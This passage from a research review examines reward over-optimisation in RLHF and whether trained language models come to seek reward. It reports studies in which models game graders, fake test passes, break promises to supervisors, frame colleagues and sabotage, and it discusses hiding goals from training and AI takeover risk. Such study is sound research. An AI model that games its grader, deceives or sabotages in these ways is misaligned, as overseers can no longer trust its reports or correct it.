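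These methods use uncertainty to choose answers or train on them, but they don't make the finished assistant unsure what people want. That kind of uncertainty made the robot in the off-switch game defer. Dragan, who worked on that research at Berkeley, said in 2024 that models need to understand that people want them to ask for oversight before consequential decisions, and that developers should give them an incentive to do so. Developers can train that behaviour directly, but a model that has learned to ask in familiar situations may not ask in new ones. The theorists' robot would ask in any situation where it was unsure enough.

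### What developers do now

Developers mostly try to improve the reward or limit how long they train on it. For example, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained a model with 106 billion parameters. They began reinforcement learning with mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, and left RLHF until last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit. This order shortened the model's training on that reward. RLHF still raised the model's win rates on two sets of open-ended tasks by 6 and 14 percentage points. The researchers note that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full comparisons.

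Fresh human feedback also helps, but Wang and colleagues report that each round of retraining the reward model helps less than the last. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning implies the same. If developers divide training into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by βd · log k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. This assumes that α and β stay constant across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

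Developers can't choose a reward model by its accuracy alone. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is the best possible choice for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Early theory also offered no numbers for how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data behind its reward model, which is the question *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from.

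### Whether practitioners used the theory

Gao and colleagues knew the theory when they measured over-optimisation. They used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret their curves and cited both Taylor and Everitt on ways to reduce the problem. John Schulman, one of the three authors, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The study was therefore not an independent discovery of the problem, but its measurements could still have contradicted the theory.

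The remedies have a more mixed history. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's work as a way to reduce over-optimisation in general, but don't say that the KL penalty came from it. *From Curiosity to Caution* takes its uncertainty penalty from a 2021 paper by Jin and colleagues. The Amazon team explains its order of training by how easily a model can exploit each reward. Carey found that Mishra and colleagues had arrived at quantilization independently in 2017 while working on planning. Engineers who saw a model exploit an imperfect score had good reason to try limiting the search, even if they had not read about quantilizers.

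### Verdicts on the diagnosis and the prescriptions

Theorists explained why heavy optimisation would expose a reward's errors before there was evidence from language models. Researchers later confirmed the diagnosis when they found that the gold score fell as the proxy score rose. The general idea came from economists and was by then about forty years old. The theorists explained how it would affect machines that learn their rewards, and showed that treating a reward as mere evidence would not always help.

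The theorists were less accurate about what the failure would look like. Optimisation against an imperfect reward model brought large improvements before it did harm, and the decline that Gao and colleagues measured was gradual enough to predict. Developers could therefore build useful assistants by stopping the optimisation in time. The theorists were right to warn against maximising a flawed reward, but developers couldn't work out from that warning where to stop.

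The proposed remedies have a weaker record. Quantilizers behave as Taylor proved they would, but their guarantee is useful only when harm is rare to begin with, and the experiments that tested them by name used grids and simple games. Best-of-n provides a similar limit, but reranking answers is such an obvious idea that its use is little evidence of Taylor's influence. Developers have partly adopted the proposal to account for uncertainty about the reward, using ensembles and cautious scoring. The larger proposal, a machine that defers to people because it is unsure what they want, is untested in deployed assistants, since standard RLHF doesn't produce such a machine.

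## Do feedback-trained models pursue their reward?

The early theorems mostly describe agents that choose actions for the reward they expect, like the robot in the off-switch game or Everitt's diamond collectors. Rewarding a network during training doesn't guarantee that it will choose actions this way, so most of the theorems apply to RLHF only to the extent that training produces such an agent.

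A model is reward-seeking if it works out what would earn reward and acts on that. This is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which only requires that a model earn reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that either can occur without the other. The boat that circled a lagoon for points was hacking its reward but had no concept of reward. A coding model might see how to fake its test results but decide not to because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward, even though it does what its developers wanted.

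### What a reward does to a network

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that many people had misunderstood what reward does. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the usual RLHF algorithms. In the simplest of them, a model with parameters w gives an output y to a prompt x and earns a reward r. Training then changes the parameters by

Δw = α · r · ∇ log π(y|x)

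Here α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes y more probable. A positive reward r makes the model more likely to produce y again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward only sets the size and sign of the change. The model doesn't receive it as an input, and the formula doesn't require the model to have a concept of reward or to want it.

In Turner's example, someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and heading for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to press the button itself. Doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish would then clear less of it.

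Turner argued that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that want reward. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people don't make spreading their genes their main aim, a comparison Soares had also used in 2015. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours heading for red objects just as strongly as wanting reward.

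Turner also rejected an argument based on theorems that prove reinforcement learning finds the best policy. Those theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly, but a real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Turner's argument does not cover every algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the argument, cites an objection by the writer gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward does, and most of the agents in the early theorems work like that. Turner accepted that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with unlimited computing power, optimises reward, but he thought we could learn little from it about the networks people train.

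Evan Hubinger and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2019, outside the value learning debate. They separated the objective that training optimises from the objective a trained model pursues, if it pursues one. They also warned that a model with a different objective might behave well during training so that training would not change its objective. Within the debate, Leike and colleagues had come close to this distinction in 2018 with their reward-result gap, but it was the last of the five challenges they listed. Most value learning theorists asked which objective a machine should have and assumed the machine would pursue it.

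### Why varied training might produce a reward-seeker

In 2025, Turner admitted a weakness in his argument. He had pictured an agent that learns about reward only after it has acquired other goals, as people form friendships long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore think about its grader early on, and if those thoughts lead to high scores, training will strengthen them.

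*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking strategies are more likely to dominate if training is varied. In a simplified version of the model, each update doubles the weight of every strategy that would have earned reward on that task. A habit that suits only one task starts with a weight of 0.01, while the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward starts at 0.000001. After 20 updates on a single task, the habit is still 10,000 times stronger, because both have doubled 20 times. If the 20 updates are on 20 different tasks, each task's habit doubles only once, to 0.02. The general strategy doubles every time and reaches about 1.05, which makes it roughly 50 times stronger than any of the habits.

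But doing what the user wants also works on every task, so variety strengthens it just as much. The two strategies lead to different behavior only when the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If following the user's wishes also starts at 1 in 100, pleasing the grader needs 14 such cases to overtake it, because 2¹⁴ is about 16,000. On these assumptions, variety explains why general strategies replace narrow habits, but which general strategy becomes strongest depends on each one's starting strength and how often the grader is wrong.

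*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. Shapira's formula for sycophancy has the same form, since it also depends on the covariance between a trait and the weight that training gives each output. In one experiment, a small policy chose from a finite list of actions, which made exact calculation possible. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait still became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if the correlation was negative. Rewarding a model only for working code could therefore still strengthen a habit of thinking about graders, if such thinking helps to produce working code.

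Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups proposed a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which they tested on several training set-ups and models. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

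Neither the equation nor the framework implies that a trained model must seek reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because the goal is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of various related motives. Researchers therefore have to test what a given model has learned.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

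Such a test is difficult because a good grader rewards what people want, so a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One set implied that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded a particular coding style and that users preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

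gap = R(grader wants f, users want g) − R(grader wants g, users want f)

where f and g are alternative styles, such as single and double quotation marks, and R is how often the model uses f. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The documents had to describe two authorities with opposing preferences, because models inferred what any authority left out would want. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured one style, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified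 which authority each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

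In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
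| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version already broke the promise almost 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to break promises. Its behavior after seeing them showed that it would mostly stop if it believed that honesty earned reward. Its written reasoning often made the choice explicit, which makes this an unusually clear case of a model knowing what its developers want without being guided by it.

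Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points in its released form and 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Højmark and colleagues also describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that this representation was helping the model to score well.

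These results are evidence against a strong version of Turner's view, in which trained models only have habits and pay no attention to reward. They are weaker evidence that the models ultimately want reward, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whatever the reason. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might please the grader so that training doesn't change some other goal.

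Turner has said that a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would prove him wrong if it met two conditions. It would have to choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied situations. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. The o3 experiments did not offer the model a choice between reward and finishing the task. As evidence for his view, Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models have become much more capable since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

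The test has other limits. Some models recognise it, including GPT‑5.5, which treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer. A low gap may therefore mean that a model has guessed what the researchers hope to see. The effect may also depend on the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one family of models, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

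The o3 run also relied on automatic graders. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to vary with context. They suggested, but did not test, that a chat model trained by RLHF might be more aware of what earns approval in conversation than in code.

### Rewarding one fault and getting others

A model can also change in ways unrelated to what its grader checks. In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about three ways to fake a pass on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. One was to end the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, where these tricks worked. Cheating on the tasks led to sabotage and deception.

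A team at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models, because outsiders could not examine Claude or Anthropic's training tasks. When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Misbehaviour outside the training tasks was less consistent. The worst model misbehaved 6.4% of the time on average across six evaluations. Much of this came from one evaluation, in which it framed a colleague 27% of the time.

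Learning about the tricks from documents led one model to frame the colleague in up to 65% of cases. But a control model, trained on the same tasks with the tricks disabled, also came to behave somewhat worse. In two of the four models, the documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so reward cannot have caused that part of the change. Anthropic had not seen this early increase.

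The team also had less success with Anthropic's remedy of telling models that cheating was acceptable. A prompt that asked for cheating produced the highest average rate of misbehaviour, although the rates were low and the margins of error wide. So far, there is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but how often this happens, and whether permission to cheat prevents it, seems to depend on the model and its training.

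One experiment supports Turner's account. A researcher took a model that the team had released and deleted all the reasoning it would normally write before answering. The model still cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts, and it generally implemented the trick correctly even though it could no longer solve the problem. This looks much more like a reinforced habit than a plan to earn reward. The team suspected that, with only three tricks available, it was easiest for a model to learn the tricks themselves. They thought a wider range might have taught it to look for loopholes in general, which is consistent with the earlier argument about varied training.

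Developers might hope to prevent such changes by giving a model a good character first. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. Before this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests. After 60 steps it did so for 82%, compared with 60% for models that had been given character training based on a constitution. After 120 steps there was little difference. When the researchers also kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was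 still 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so such a rule can't explain the delay.

The character-trained models did reason differently from the original model. 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". This was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers, and it often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot gave similar justifications. Training had changed what these models did without removing the rules from their reasoning, and nothing in that reasoning suggests they were pursuing a high score.

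In the other experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one benchmark of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the character-trained models learned to cheat as well. The character-trained models still cheated less than the original on simple written tasks unlike those used in training. The rewarded behavior also spread little in the harmful-request experiment. The original model became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests rewritten as code, but barely more willing to answer plain ones or ones presented as stories. The penalty for answering plain requests probably helped to limit the spread.

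Good behaviour can also generalise. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. Adversarial pressure did not remove the improvement.

Value learning theory had no equivalent of this. In its models, a learner that receives a misleading reward forms a wrong belief about what people value. It might conclude that they want tests to pass by any means, and then cheat on every test. It would treat colleagues badly only if it had also misjudged how much people value colleagues. A designer could have linked the two mistakes by giving the learner a prior in which people who approve of cheating tend to approve of cruelty. The early papers did not consider this, and such a prior would still describe the character of the people giving the feedback, not the learner's.

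Language models seem to make a different connection. They have learned from human writing which kinds of conduct go together, so training that makes a model cheat may also make it act more like the sort of character who cheats. This would explain Anthropic's finding that permission to cheat stopped the spread, because someone who uses an approved shortcut isn't dishonest. The mixed results with open models are a reason for caution. The agents in the early theory had beliefs and a utility function but no character, so the theory gave no reason to look for such an effect.

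### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's later claim is compatible with his 2016 argument that a sensibly designed value learner gains nothing by manipulating its teacher. The 2016 argument was about a Bayesian agent, which considers why a person gave a good rating, whereas training on scores strengthens whatever behavior earned a good rating. Developers mostly built systems trained on scores, partly because of Christiano's own work on RLHF.

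The experiments support his premise better than his forecast. They show that some models learn to exploit graders, and that at least one gave more weight to its grader's verdict as training continued. A takeover would also require a model to keep seeking reward after deployment, plan well beyond a single task, and conclude that taking control would serve its aims. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the process that rewards it, but they describe this as an extreme case and did not test for it.

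### How far the theorems apply

Turner was right that reward changes a network's parameters. Whether the network also comes to pursue reward is an empirical question. The theorists were therefore wrong to assume that reinforcement learning in general produces systems that maximise their expected reward. But one of Turner's main reasons for expecting reward-seeking to be rare was that agents would learn about reward too late, which is not true of language models.

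For models trained heavily with automatic graders, the evidence partly supports the prediction that training produces agents that pursue reward. The later version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it predicted would score well, the kind of response the theorems assume. The prediction is untested for models trained only on human ratings.

The early results also differ in how much they assume. Over-optimisation can happen without a reward-seeking agent, because training or simply choosing among samples can exploit a flawed score. A model can hide a mess from an inspector out of reinforced habit or because it seeks reward, so finding that models do this doesn't settle which explanation is right. The theorems about rigging assume the most, because they describe an agent that looks ahead to what it will later learn about its reward and acts now to change what it will learn. o3 followed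 the grader's current wishes, which is much less than the theorems assume.

A better test would train several copies of one language model on human comparisons, with the same total amount of training for each. Some copies would see ten kinds of task and others a thousand. Researchers would also add known errors to the ratings at different rates. At several stages, they would repeat Højmark's test with documents about what raters reward and what users want, using everyday conversations as well as code. They would then offer each model the choice Turner described, between finishing a task for no reward and earning the reward without finishing it.

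If models do more of what they believe raters want as training becomes more varied, even when the ratings contain few errors, then variety itself encourages reward-seeking. If this happens only when errors are common, developers could prevent much of it by improving the ratings. If the models' behaviour hardly changes with their beliefs about raters, Turner's account fits RLHF well. Repeating the experiment with a model whose pretraining data contained nothing about AI or reward would show whether reward-seeking comes from RLHF or from what people have written about AI.
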